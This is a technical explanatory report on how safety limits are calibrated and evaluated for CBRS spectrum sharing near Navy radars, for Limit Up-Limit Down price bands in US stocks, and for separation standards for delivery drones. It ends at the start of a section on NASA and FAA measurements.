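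### How a SAS decides which transmitters must stop

The SAS cannot measure interference on board a ship, so it predicts it with a calculation called the *aggregate interference model*.

1. It lists the transmitters that use the radar's channel within a set distance of the protection area. This surrounding zone is the area's *neighbourhood*, and the SAS ignores transmitters outside it.
2. For each transmitter on the list, it estimates the *path loss*, which is how much the signal weakens on its way to a point in the protection area. The estimate comes from the Irregular Terrain Model, a standard program that takes account of distance and hills.
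3. It adds up the power that would reach a radar antenna at that point. The calculation assumes an antenna 50 metres high with a beam 3 degrees wide.
4. It compares the total with a protection threshold. For coastal areas this is −144 dBm in each 10 MHz channel, or about 4 billionths of a billionth of a watt.
5. If the total is too high, it puts the strongest contributors on a *move list* until the rest fit under the threshold. Transmitters on the move list must stop when the radar appears.

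Engineers express these quantities in decibels (dB), a scale on which 10 dB is a factor of ten and 3 dB is roughly a factor of two. "dBm" means decibels relative to one milliwatt. The total interference is

I = 10 log₁₀ Σ 10^((Pᵢ − Lᵢ + Gᵢ)/10)

where Pᵢ is the power of transmitter i, Lᵢ is its path loss and Gᵢ is an adjustment for the direction of the radar's beam. G is zero for a transmitter in the centre of the beam and negative for the others. The formula turns each decibel value back into ordinary power before adding, because decibels themselves do not add up.

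Suppose five 50-watt (47 dBm) transmitters all lie in the centre of the beam. The interference figures below are in billionths of a billionth of a watt, so the threshold is 4.

| Transmitter | Assumed path loss | Interference | Interference with 5 dB more loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 185 dB | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| B | 188 dB | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| C | 190 dB | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| D | 193 dB | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| E | 196 dB | 1.3 | 0.4 |
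| Total | | about 33 | about 10 |

With the first set of losses, only D and E can transmit together without exceeding the threshold, so A, B and C must stop. If the model assumes 5 dB more loss on every path, C can keep transmitting too, even though the transmitters and the radar are unchanged.

Real path loss varies with the weather and with details that no terrain map contains. The original model handled this by drawing random losses many times and taking the 95th percentile of the total. *Deterministic Move Lists for Federal Incumbent Protection in the CBRS Band* points out that two runs of the reference calculation on the same transmitters can therefore produce different move lists. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) derived upper and lower bounds on the total that are the same on every run. This consistency is especially useful when several SASs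 manage transmitters near the same radar.

Network owners can also adapt to the limit. Souryal and Nguyen (2019), in *Effect of Federal Incumbent Activity on CBRS Commercial Service*, modelled what happens when a company lowers its antennas. Each antenna covers less ground, but its signal is weaker when it reaches the radar, so the SAS stops its transmissions less often. In some cases the company gained more from fewer interruptions than it lost in coverage.

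### Laboratory tests and the first commercial service

Before a SAS could serve customers, it had to pass laboratory certification. NIST's *SAS Incumbent Protection* (2022) describes the test procedures and reference software that the regulator uses to check whether a SAS meets the requirements for protecting the Navy and other incumbents from harmful interference. These tests are good for finding programming errors, but they don't detect path loss errors in the standard propagation model, because the reference software uses the same model.

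The FCC cleared five companies for an initial commercial deployment in September 2019. Each had to run its SAS with real customers for at least 30 days and then report to the agency. In January 2020 the FCC approved four of them for full service, after judging that their systems followed the rules in practice. A month of light early traffic could show that the systems registered transmitters and responded to alerts. It could not show much about the combined interference from hundreds of thousands of transmitters, because that many had not yet been installed.

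The FCC could still accept that risk more easily than an aircraft regulator could, because the limits were strict, a SAS can remotely stop a transmission within minutes, and the network grew over years. The weak point was that nobody had planned a measurement at the radars to check whether the limits were right.

### What the measurements cover

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's use of radio, began collecting data from SAS operators in 2021. NTIA's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* (2023) covers April 2021 to January 2023. The number of active transmitters grew by 121% over those 21 months, and by the end more than 70% were in rural areas. About 45% of the national total, or 128,351 transmitters, were in counties affected by protection areas.

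NTIA's 2024 update, *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data*, found 400,403 active transmitters in July 2024, including 198,864 in counties affected by the protection areas. During 2023, companies added more transmitters in those counties than elsewhere. The protection areas evidently did not stop companies from investing nearby, although the figures do not show how much more companies would have built without the restrictions.

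Both analyses use records of what each SAS authorised. An authorised transmitter may be idle or running below its maximum power, and the records contain no radar readings. The analyses therefore measure exposure but do not directly measure harm.

To find out whether the sharing worked, the Defense Information Systems Agency, part of the Department of Defense, commissioned a five-year assessment from the National Advanced Spectrum and Communications Test Network (NASCTN), a group of federal agencies that NIST hosts. *NASCTN CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (McGillivray, Nguyen and Schumann, 2024) describes the design. The team placed radio sensors around Norfolk in Virginia and San Diego in California, both major naval ports, and at Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base with a permanently active protection area. Another sensor in Boulder, Colorado, far from any coastal radar, serves as a control.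 Some sensors sit among clusters of transmitters, while others monitor many clusters from a distance. One on Catalina Island, off Los Angeles, has a view of the mainland.

Each sensor listens to one 10 MHz channel for four seconds, then moves to the next, and returns to the same channel after about 90 seconds. This is often enough to check whether transmitters stop transmitting within the 300 seconds allowed. MITRE (2026), the research organisation that helped to build the equipment, reported that the sensors worked more than 98% of the time over nearly 4,000 sensor-days of deployment.

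The sensors cannot directly measure whether interference is below the threshold because their own electronic noise, about −98 dBm per channel, is some 40,000 times the −144 dBm that the model allows at a radar. The most sensitive antenna in the design reduces that gap only about a hundredfold. Researchers must instead measure stronger signals near the transmitters and use a model to estimate what reaches a ship, but that estimate depends on the path-loss assumptions they want to test.

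McGillivray and colleagues compared modelled and measured signals for 1 July 2024 at a tower in Hampton, near Norfolk, and on the USS Midway, a museum ship in San Diego. They listed many reasons why the two could differ. For example, the SAS operators had altered the transmitter data to protect their customers, and the team did not know each transmitter's actual power or antenna direction. A single nearby transmitter could also dominate a reading. The team stressed that the calculated power is a protection criterion, not a forecast of what a sensor will record.

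NASCTN also scaled back the project. It had planned to test the coastal radar sensors with a Navy ship to measure how often they detected it and how often they raised false alarms. In a response to comments on its later test plan, NASCTN (2024) explained that directly validating the FCC's rules had depended on additional data it never received, so it would study the general behaviour of the band instead.

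The project later ran some active tests during coordinated exercises in the harbours of Norfolk and San Diego, measuring the whole chain from a military radar switching on to commercial transmitters going quiet. Sanders and Schumann's August 2026 conference talk, *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification* (2026), described these tests and said the project had more than 20 sensor-years of data. It did not include the response times or a verdict on whether the radars were adequately protected. NASCTN's *SEA Data* offers free downloads of the sensor readings from summer 2024 to summer 2026, so outside researchers can now examine them.

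### Why regulators loosened the limits in 2024

In June 2024, NTIA asked the FCC to let SAS operators change the interference model. NTIA's letter, *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2024), sets out three changes.

The largest change lowers the assumed amount of transmission. The old model assumed every transmitter sent at full power all the time, but in practice these networks alternate between sending and receiving on the same frequency and are rarely full. The new model assumes that a transmitter sends during 80% of the time available and that the network carries 20% of its maximum load. Multiplying the two gives 16%, a reduction of 8 dB. In the worked example, this change alone would cut the number of transmitters that must stop from three to one.

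Another change accounts for *clutter*, the buildings and trees that weaken a signal near the ground. The SAS adds a typical loss from a formula published by the International Telecommunication Union, but only for antennas no more than 6 metres high and at least 250 metres from the protection area.

NTIA also changed how the model treats uncertainty about path loss. The Irregular Terrain Model's reliability and confidence factors control how cautious its estimate is. Setting both to 50% gives the median loss, and the SAS no longer draws random losses to find the 95th percentile of the total.

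Because the new model uses the median path loss, it may underestimate the total interference from many transmitters. If the true loss on a path is 10 dB below the median, interference is ten times the prediction, and if it is 10 dB above, interference is a tenth of the prediction. When those two errors are equally likely, the average is about five times the prediction, and with many transmitters the total tends towards the average. Other assumptions are cautious and raise the estimate. For instance, the SAS still starts from each transmitter's maximum authorised power, although many use less.

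NTIA kept the −144 dBm threshold for tolerated interference, but the new model predicted less interference than the old one. The regulators in effect decided that the old model had overestimated interference and made the limits too tight.

The neighbourhoods shrank sharply as a result. McGillivray and colleagues show that, for higher-power outdoor transmitters with antennas above 6 metres, the neighbourhood around the protection area off Norfolk shrank from 368 km to 80 km. Nationally, the number of people living outside all such neighbourhoods was to rise from about 168 million to 240 million. The difference is the widely quoted 72 million people who would gain "uninterrupted access". RCR Wireless' *CBRS sharing system to be tweaked, enable more uninterrupted spectrum access* attributes this figure to the FCC, but it also appears in NTIA's letter. It includes all residents of the areas released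 from the limit, whether or not they use CBRS or had ever lost service. According to New America's *CBRS 2.0 Frequently Asked Questions*, an industry explainer whose contact is a Google engineer, the population inside the neighbourhoods for low-power transmitters near the ground fell from about 55 million to fewer than 10 million.

The FCC agreed to the request the next day, on condition that each SAS operator first show that it could apply the new model correctly. NTIA had asked for tests away from the live network. The operators ran the tests themselves and sent the results to the government for review. Like the original certification, the tests checked the software against the model. The changes took effect in late July.

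Measurement seems to have played a small part in the decision. New America's explainer credits "more than four years of experience" with sharing, and NTIA's letter mentions greater confidence through experience. Neither presents measurements of interference at a radar or data to support the 20% load figure. NASCTN's published sensor record begins in summer 2024, after the decision was made, so it offers at most a few weeks under the old limits for comparison. The military may have relied on unpublished measurements. The public evidence suggests that engineers replaced assumptions they knew were unrealistic with more plausible ones, and that regulators were comfortable with the change because several years had passed without a publicised problem.

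This was a reasonable way to correct an excessive estimate, since no real network transmits at full power all the time. But the new figures can go out of date. If the average network load rises from 20% to 60%, each transmitter will cause three times the interference that the model predicts. SAS operators and NASCTN could track the load, and regulators could make the 8 dB allowance depend on it.

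### Does a lack of reported interference prove the limits safe?

Supporters of CBRS often argue that the limits must be safe because nobody has reported harmful interference to a Navy radar. The lack of reports is some evidence of safety. If the sharing had left radars near major ports unable to detect targets, the Navy would have had good reason to stop it and would hardly have agreed to looser limits in 2024.

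To turn the record into a rate, though, an analyst would need to know T in the zero-event bound of 3/T, which is the number of hours that radars spent within reach of working transmitters on the same channel. The Navy does not publicise where and when its radars run, and hours in mid-ocean or off a coast with few transmitters would add little or nothing to T.

The bound also assumes that someone notices and reports every event. Interference slightly above the threshold would raise the background noise a little, so the radar would detect a small or distant target later than it should. The crew might never know, or might blame the weather or another ship. If crews recognised and reported only one case in ten, the upper bound on the true rate would be ten times higher. Some reports could also be secret, in which case the public record would be empty whether or not interference had occurred.

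Missed detections by the coastal sensors would be even harder to notice. If a sensor fails to detect a radar, the SAS does not suspend any transmissions to protect it, and the SAS log looks the same as on a day with no ship nearby. This is why NASCTN's original plan to test the sensors with a Navy ship was so important.

Finally, the system operated under the old limits until July 2024. Four quiet years with a 368 km neighbourhood are some evidence that those limits were not too loose, but they cannot show that 80 km is enough.

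The federal agencies have supported the sharing without endorsing this argument. When they announced the changes, the Navy's chief information officer said the service was committed to sharing that would "appropriately balance national economic and defense priorities". Her statement (NTIA, 2024) does not mention the interference record. NTIA adds in its letter that commercial users still must not cause harmful interference to federal systems, wherever they are, and that the president can order transmitters to shut down even outside the neighbourhoods. The military also paid for years of independent measurements, which would have made little sense if it had considered a lack of complaints sufficient.

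### The band since the 2024 changes

In August 2024, the FCC proposed writing the dynamic protection areas into its permanent rules and asked whether to allow higher power. By early 2026 it had issued no decision. An adviser to the FCC's chairman said the agency had more immediate goals, according to Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026*.

Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026) reports that Verizon has proposed a new class of much more powerful transmitters, while AT&T has suggested moving the current users elsewhere and auctioning the frequencies. Andrew Clegg, a former Google engineer who helped design CBRS, warned that higher power would enlarge the areas around Navy radars where a SAS can order ordinary users to stop transmitting. Higher power would therefore reverse part of the 2024 gain even if the threshold stayed the same.

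Clegg's company, Valo Analytica (2026), tested the proposal with a form of shadow operation, running a separate, rule-compliant SAS on real deployment data. It calculated that if 1.3% of current transmitters switched to high power, users of the band would lose a combined capacity of more than 3 terabits per second. Opponents of higher power presented the study, and the result concerns commercial users rather than radars.

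The market for running these systems has become very concentrated. Google, one of six authorised operators, stopped accepting customers for its SAS in June 2026 and will close it on 10 June 2027. In December, Neenan (2026) reported in *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* that Google's rival Federated Wireless was urging users to prepare early for the move. Federated already handled about 83% of transmitters in June. The SAS approvals of 2020 covered four companies, each with its own software. A faulty update at Federated could now affect most of the band at once, including the transmitters nearest to Navy ports.

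## Price limits for automated trading in US stocks

Trading programs were already buying and selling shares alongside people when this pilot began. The pilot added price bands, called *Limit Up-Limit Down*, which applied to every order whether a program or a person placed it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved the bands as a pilot in May 2012. The exchanges introduced them for large stocks in April 2013 and for all others starting that August. The SEC made them permanent in April 2019.

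### The 2010 crash and the first circuit breakers

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Moise and Flaherty (2017), two SEC economists, report in *Limit Up-Limit Down Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the market closed. Cancellation can also hurt traders, because someone who bought at a collapsed price and quickly resold would lose the purchase but still owe the shares to the next buyer.

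Five weeks later the exchanges began to introduce *single-stock circuit breakers*. If a large stock's price moved 10% within five minutes, the exchange that listed it paused trading for at least five minutes. But the breakers reacted to completed trades, so they couldn't prevent the first trade at a bad price, and a single mistaken trade could halt a stock that was otherwise trading normally. Price bands were meant to block trades at bad prices before they happened.

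### How the bands work

Two data processors, which combine prices from all US exchanges, calculate the bands for each stock during the trading day.

1. The processor sets a *reference price*, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It updates this price only if the new average differs by at least 1% and the old one has stood for at least 30 seconds.
2. It places a band a fixed percentage above and below the reference price. Tier 1 covers the companies in two indexes of large stocks, the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, plus heavily traded *exchange-traded products*, which are mostly funds that investors buy and sell like shares. Its bands are 5%. Tier 2 covers nearly everything else, with bands of 10%. Stocks at or below $3 have wider bands.
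3. If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to the lower band, the stock enters a *limit state*. The same happens if the highest bid rises to the upper band. For up to 15 seconds, trades can take place only at the band price. If traders fill or withdraw all the orders at that price, normal trading resumes.
4. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a *trading pause* of five minutes, which applies on every exchange. Trading restarts with an auction.

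During the pilot, the percentages doubled in the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the day. For a stock with a reference price of $40, the bands were:

| | Normal bands | Doubled bands |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | $38 to $42 | $36 to $44 |
| Tier 2 | $36 to $44 | $32 to $48 |

Price bands limit how fast a stock's price can change without capping the total change. Suppose a large sale at midday leaves a $40 Tier 1 stock with a best bid of $37.80, and the lowest offer drops to the lower band of $38. Nobody can sell at $37.80 because it is outside the band, and buyers have 15 seconds to take the shares on offer at $38. If bad news caused the fall, they probably won't, and the auction after the resulting pause may set a price of $33, with new bands around it. A gradual fall may never trigger a pause, because the bands move with the five-minute average price. When that average reaches $39.60, they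 shift to $37.62 and $41.58.

A stock can also have only its best bid or only its best offer outside the bands. If the best bid is $37.50 and the lowest offer is $39, people can buy at $39 but nobody can sell at $37.50. This *straddle state* has no time limit. The listing exchange may end it by pausing trading, though Moise and Flaherty found no case of this.

### What the percentages were expected to do

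The exchanges chose wider bands for smaller stocks because their prices jump more, and doubled the bands when trading is most volatile. Moise and Flaherty describe no model that forecast how often a 5% or 10% band would bind, and only the direction of the effect was predicted, not its size. The SEC thought the bands could reduce the number of pauses, since a limit state gives the market 15 seconds to correct itself. It also thought they could reduce *clearly erroneous trades*, which exchanges cancel because they are so far from the market price.

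In its order making the bands permanent, the SEC (2019) described setting their width as a balance between two harms. Bands that are too wide let people trade at prices far from a stock's real value, while bands that are too narrow cause pauses that stop prices from adjusting to news. The SEC gave no figure for how much of either harm was acceptable, so there was also no numerical standard to compare the results with.

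### What the SEC economists found

Moise and Flaherty used the exchanges' records of band events and a public database of trades. Their main baseline was December 2012 to April 2013, when the circuit breakers were in force. They compared it with June to August 2013, when only Tier 1 stocks had bands, and with May to August 2014, when all stocks had bands all day.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
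| Limit states, May–August 2014 | 181 | 962,919 |
| Straddle states, May–August 2014 | 302 | 2,073,497 |
| Pauses, May–August 2014 | 16 | 2,279 |
| Pauses per day, circuit breakers | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Pauses per day, bands in 2014 | 0.21 | 29.19 |
| Cancelled trades per day, circuit breakers | 152 | 110 |
| Cancelled trades per day, bands in 2014 | 160 | 120 |

The bands halved the number of pauses for Tier 1 stocks, as the SEC had hoped, but pauses became about 60 times as common for Tier 2 stocks, even though their bands were wider. Moise and Flaherty suggest that this increase occurred because some stocks started the day with a misleading reference price and because the bands were narrower than the circuit breakers' triggers, especially for Tier 2. They conclude that the bands did not reduce clearly erroneous trades in either tier.

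The evidence for that last conclusion is mixed. The trade database doesn't record why a trade was cancelled, so the count includes some trades cancelled for other reasons and misses some erroneous trades. In Tier 2 the number of cancelled trades rose by 9%, but their share of all trades fell from 0.00177% to 0.00154%.

The first stage of the pilot also provides a rough control group, because only Tier 1 had bands while Tier 2 was still under the circuit breakers. During that stage, cancelled trades fell from the baseline by 25% in Tier 1 and 39% in Tier 2. Something other than the bands was evidently reducing cancellations in both tiers, so the fall in Tier 1 is weak evidence that the bands worked.

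The exchanges' own assessment in 2015 was more favourable because they counted cancelled trades differently. According to the SEC's order, they counted the days when a stock had at least six cancelled trades, and found fewer such days under the bands. Moise and Flaherty counted every cancelled trade, so one faulty program could add hundreds to their total. The exchanges' method better measures how often something goes wrong, while Moise and Flaherty's also reflects how many trades each failure affects.

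### Why the same count supports opposite conclusions

The number of pauses measures only how often the price limits stopped trading. Any one pause may have stopped a panic or interrupted a dip that would have ended by itself a few seconds later.

Moise and Flaherty tried to separate these cases by checking prices about a minute after trading resumed. The price had returned to its earlier range after 87% of Tier 1 pauses and 46% of Tier 2 pauses in 2014. Another 53% of Tier 2 pauses were in stocks with less than $1,000 of trading in the minute before. Pauses were supposed to accommodate lasting price changes, but only 1% of Tier 2 pauses, and none in Tier 1, led to a clearly different price.

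This suggests that the bands were too tight, but prices would also return to their earlier range if the bands were working well, because a pause gives buyers time to notice that a stock has become too cheap. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the price would have done without the pause.

In Tier 2, 36% of trading pauses fell between 9:45 and 9:50 am, five of the day's 390 minutes. The doubled bands narrowed at 9:45, so a quote that had been inside them a minute earlier could now be outside, although nothing had happened to the stock. More than 4,000 straddle states in Tier 2 lasted over half an hour, which also suggests that the bands were too narrow or in the wrong place.

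A high count of clearly erroneous trades, by contrast, could mean that the bands were too loose, since each one is a bad trade that the bands failed to block. But the count also depends on the exchanges' cancellation guidelines. For Tier 1 stocks above $50 and Tier 2 stocks above $25, these let exchanges cancel some trades at prices that the bands allowed. A high count could therefore also mean that the cancellation rule was too strict.

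### The stress test of 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, US stocks opened sharply lower. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the main findings of an SEC staff note on that morning. The most actively traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. Five minutes later it was back above its opening price.

The bands caused 1,278 pauses that day, about as many as in 43 average trading days in the summer of 2014. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, while 80% of such products had none, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

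A fund that holds shares should trade close to the value of those shares, but on the morning of August 24, 2015, traders often couldn't tell what that value was. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. For exchange-traded products, the number of shares offered or sought near the current price was more than 90% below normal. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the trading pauses to this drop in orders and a surge in trading. Trading was more likely to pause in funds whose prices usually moved closely with the S&P 500.

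Many of the pauses delayed the recovery. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), of the fund company BlackRock, counted 773 pauses at the upper band and 505 at the lower. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, also reports that SEC staff emphasized that 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. If a fund worth $40 reopened at $30 because few people took part in the auction, the doubled Tier 1 bands would be $27 and $33. As buyers pushed the price back towards $40, it would reach the upper band at $33, which could trigger another pause.

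The same morning gave some evidence that the bands were too loose. The stocks of six of the 41 largest companies fell to more than 20% below Friday's close soon after they opened, and much of the decline came in a very short burst of trading. Only one of the six stocks had a trading pause.

A separate circuit breaker, which halts trading across the whole market if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, was not triggered. The index used Friday's closing price for every NYSE stock that had not yet opened there, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. The fall calculated from live trades was about 8%.

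Wrong reference prices also caused pauses on quiet days, especially in thinly traded stocks. If a stock didn't trade in the opening auction, the processor used the midpoint between the best bid and the lowest offer as the first reference price. Suppose a Tier 2 stock closed at $40, and the next morning the only orders were a bid at $10 and an offer at $50. The reference price would be $30, and the upper band, even at double the usual width, would be $36. A sensible bid of $36 would then start a limit state. Unlike on 24 August, when prices moved violently, the pause would come from a wrong reference price and not from a change in the stock's price. Wider bands would have made such pauses less common but left the reference price wrong.

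### The changes before the bands became permanent

In 2016 the SEC approved a simple correction that has the processor use the previous day's closing price as the reference price if a stock opens without a trade. In the example, the reference price would be $40 and a bid of $36 would cause no trouble. The number of pauses then dropped, according to exchange data and an SEC staff study cited in the SEC's 2019 order.

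The next changes, in November 2017, dealt with the repeated pauses of 24 August. Until then, if the listing exchange could not reopen a stock within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it without an auction. Now they must wait for the listing exchange's auction, which brings all the orders together and should give a more accurate price. The exchanges also agreed on a common procedure for extending an auction and gradually widening its permitted price range if it doesn't produce a price within that range. When the SEC made the bands permanent, the exchanges had not yet published data on how well these changes had worked, though they reported that the bands had worked well in a volatile period in February 2018.

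The April 2019 order also ended the doubling of the bands in the first 15 minutes of trading. The exchanges said that the narrowing at 9:45 was causing needless pauses and that a disproportionate number of erroneous trades happened while the bands were wide. The order ended the doubling at the close as well for Tier 2 stocks above $3. Those doubled bands allowed a swing of up to 40% of the reference price from one band to the other, and very few trades took place in the added range.

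This time the exchanges had made a numerical prediction by applying the narrower bands to past data. They found that limit states and pauses at the open could quadruple for stocks and triple for exchange-traded products. They also argued that the increase might never happen, because traders would adjust their quotes to the new bands. The SEC noted that analysing the traders' response beforehand would have been impractical. It did not make its approval depend on whether the increase happened, but it noted the exchanges' promise to analyse the results in a later annual report.

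### Evaluation since 2019

The pilot did not assign bands to stocks at random. Each tier received them as a group, so comparisons over time also reflect changes in volatility, trading volume and technology. The exchanges could have given 10% bands to half of the Tier 2 stocks and 15% bands to the other half, but pauses in one group could still have distorted the comparison by affecting the other. Research that Moise and Flaherty review found that when one stock pauses, trading in related stocks becomes heavier and more expensive.

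The latest evaluation, the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), lists 10,763 pauses in 2025, or 43 a day, 22% more than in 2024. About 65% were in Tier 2 company stocks priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of all securities. Limit states averaged 389 a day, compared with about 12,300 in Moise and Flaherty's 2014 data. The corrected opening price probably explains part of that drop, although the two counts may also be based on different filters.

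There were 7.3 pauses a day in the first 15 minutes of trading in 2025, compared with about 7.1 in the summer of 2014. The 2016 correction had already removed many pauses before the bands narrowed, so these similar figures do not show that the predicted quadrupling failed to happen.

The committee concluded that the bands needed no recalibration. Its members represent the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, so the organisations that run the bands are also judging them. The committee based its conclusion on counts of limit states, straddle states and pauses, which measure how often the bands interfere with trading. These counts can reveal bands that are too tight, but they do not capture bad trades made within the bands.

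Some exchanges now plan to trade for 23 hours a day on weekdays, but the bands cover only normal trading hours. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued in August, adds temporary bands from 9 pm to 4 am. The lower band will be 20% below the official close or the last trade by 7:45 pm, whichever is lower, and the upper band will be 20% above whichever is higher. Both will stay fixed all night. A stock that closes at $40 and last trades at $42 before the cutoff will have bands of $32 and $50.40. Reaching a band will not cause an automatic pause, but the listing exchange can halt the stock for the rest of the night.

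The exchanges chose 20% because private venues that already trade overnight use the same figure. The exchanges will collect data under these bands and then propose permanent ones. The order does not specify what results would justify a wider or narrower band. The SEC expected overnight protection to start on 6 December 2026.

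## Delivery drones in shared low-altitude airspace

Delivery drones in the United States usually fly below 400 feet, where air traffic controllers don't keep aircraft apart. Two operating limits are used instead. A drone must keep a set distance from crewed aircraft, and to avoid other drones, it must stay inside a block of airspace that its operator has reserved for a set time. Engineers derived the distance from simulated encounters. Operators choose the size of each block, and most of the evidence about the blocks comes from trials.

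### How simulated encounters led to 2,000 feet

US flight rules give no distance for staying "well clear" of other aircraft, but a drone's software needs one. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that a research panel of the government's Unmanned Aircraft Systems Executive Committee had set the boundary as a cylinder measuring 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. This was a working definition, subject to further validation.

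The cylinder is large enough if, in simulated encounters without avoiding action, at most 10% of the aircraft that enter it come within the near-miss distance of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A rough calculation supports a radius of about 2,000 feet. If aircraft fly straight and level through the cylinder and are equally likely to pass at any sideways distance and any height within it, a quarter of them (500/2,000) will pass within 500 feet horizontally. Of these, 40% (100/250) will also be within 100 feet vertically, which makes 10% of the total. Real aircraft turn, climb and prefer certain heights, so the exact match is partly luck, but the calculation does show that a smaller radius would raise the share, to 20% at 1,000 feet.

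The time left to react depends on speed, although the 10% figure does not. An aircraft closing at 100 knots covers 2,000 feet in about 12 seconds, and one closing at 250 knots takes less than 5. The drone therefore has to detect most aircraft well before they reach the cylinder.

### The risk ratio

Engineers use a *risk ratio* to measure how well a drone avoids other aircraft. This is the rate of an unwanted event when the drone takes avoiding action, divided by the rate in the same encounters when it does not. A ratio of 1 means the avoidance system makes no difference, and 0 means it prevents every event. For aircraft that do not broadcast their position, the ASTM standard sets a ratio of 0.5 for entries into the cylinder and 0.3 for near misses.

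In a hypothetical set of 1,000 simulated encounters, 200 aircraft enter the cylinder and 20 have a near miss if the drone does nothing. With an avoidance system that just meets the standard, 100 enter and 6 have a near miss. The standard does not cap the number of near misses, so if growth in drone traffic led to ten times as many encounters, the same system would allow 60. ASSURE's researchers warn that their simulations may need updating for this reason as the number of drones grows.

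The researchers wanted to check whether the standard's ratios of 0.5 and 0.3 match what human pilots achieve. In an eye-tracking study, student pilots in Mississippi called out other aircraft when they saw them, and learned the purpose of the test only afterwards. The other aircraft were a light aeroplane, a helicopter and a large drone built as a 60% scale model of a Piper Cub. The researchers used the sightings to estimate β, which represents attentiveness in the eyesight formula, and then simulated thousands of encounters between two crewed aircraft. The results were in line with the standard's ratios for most values of β.

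When two pilots encounter each other, either can act to avoid a collision. If each would fail in 55% of encounters, and the failures were independent, both would fail in about 30%. A drone that the other pilot cannot see has to match that 30% failure rate on its own, so ASSURE compares the drone with the combined performance of two pilots, which is a stricter test than comparing it with one pilot.

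The flights tested how well pilots could see other aircraft, but they did not test the 2,000-foot distance. The planned routes kept the aircraft about 500 feet apart vertically, so an aircraft that followed its route never entered the cylinder, and the avoiding turns happened only in simulation. Students who have to call out aircraft may also look outside more than pilots on an ordinary trip. If so, the study overestimates how well pilots do, and a drone that matches its figures would do better than the average crewed aircraft.

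### Could the distance be smaller?

A separate ASSURE project, A68, was to validate the distance and refine it if necessary. Unifly, a company that took part, reported in January 2026 that the research had also "explored reduced horizontal separation distances under specific conditions". This is encouraging, but Unifly did not name the distances or conditions, or say how many near misses would result, so there is too little evidence to call the present limit too strict.

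An operator could still justify a smaller distance by showing that aircraft near its routes fly slowly and predictably, which would change the simulated encounters. It could also use a taller cylinder. In the rough calculation, a radius of 1,000 feet with 500 feet above and below keeps the near-miss share at 10%, though it would leave little room under an aircraft flying at 800 feet.

A68 was also to examine smaller distances for encounters between two small drones. Mosaic ATM's *Demonstration and Validation of RID DAA* calls this distance "small well clear", to avoid confusion with the distance from crewed aircraft. The company's team ran a six-day flight test in Virginia and used fast simulations to recommend values to the FAA. The reservations should keep drones from getting this close, and the distance would help them avoid each other in the air if the reservations fail.

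### How operators reserve airspace

The reservation system is called *strategic coordination*. Each drone operator uses a *service supplier*, a company or in-house system that exchanges flight plans with other suppliers under a common ASTM standard.

1. The operator declares one or more *volumes*, each with a boundary on the map, a range of heights, a start time and an end time. The drone should stay inside them for the whole flight.
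2. The supplier finds other operators' plans for the area and checks whether any volume overlaps in both space and time. Two drones may use the same airspace at different times.
3. If there is an overlap, the operator changes the route or the departure time and tries again. In the FAA's field test, the operator who had planned first kept the airspace unless the newcomer had higher priority.
4. Once the supplier accepts the plan, the operator activates it and the drone takes off. The supplier compares the drone's position with the declared volume or relies on the operator to report a departure.
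5. If the drone leaves its volume or runs past the end time, the supplier declares a new volume around it and alerts the suppliers of nearby flights.

A *conflict* in this system is an overlap between planned flight volumes. Two drones can therefore be in conflict while half a mile apart. They can also fly close together without a conflict if they stay on either side of a boundary their volumes share. Participants in the FAA's field test suggested agreeing on common buffers between volumes.

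### Choosing the size of a volume

The operator has to balance the amount of airspace it reserves against the risk that the drone will leave the reserved volume. For example, a drone flying 3 km in a straight line at 15 metres per second takes 200 seconds. The simplest reservation is a corridor 100 metres wide for the whole 200 seconds, but this keeps other drones out of the first kilometre for more than two minutes after the drone has left it.

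The operator could instead divide the corridor into four sections. The drone needs 50 seconds to cross each one, so with a 10-second margin before and after, each section would be closed for 70 seconds. This blocks only 35% as much airspace over time. But a headwind that delays the drone by 11 seconds would put it outside its reservation, even if it is exactly on its route.

Width involves the same choice. If the drone's sideways drift from wind and positioning errors follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 metres, a 100-metre corridor contains the drone about 95% of the time. A 150-metre corridor would contain it 99.7% of the time but block 50% more airspace. The wider corridor inconveniences nobody in a quiet suburb, but near a busy depot it could ground other operators' drones. If airspace goes to whoever plans first, an operator that reserves the wider corridor first isn't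 affected by those groundings.

The binding rate here is the share of plans that operators have to change because of an overlap. It is easy to underestimate from records of refused plans. In the FAA's field test, most suppliers' customers needed only one attempt on average to get a plan accepted, but they could see everyone else's plans beforehand and may have chosen a longer route or a later departure to avoid a refusal.

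### What NASA and the FAA measured

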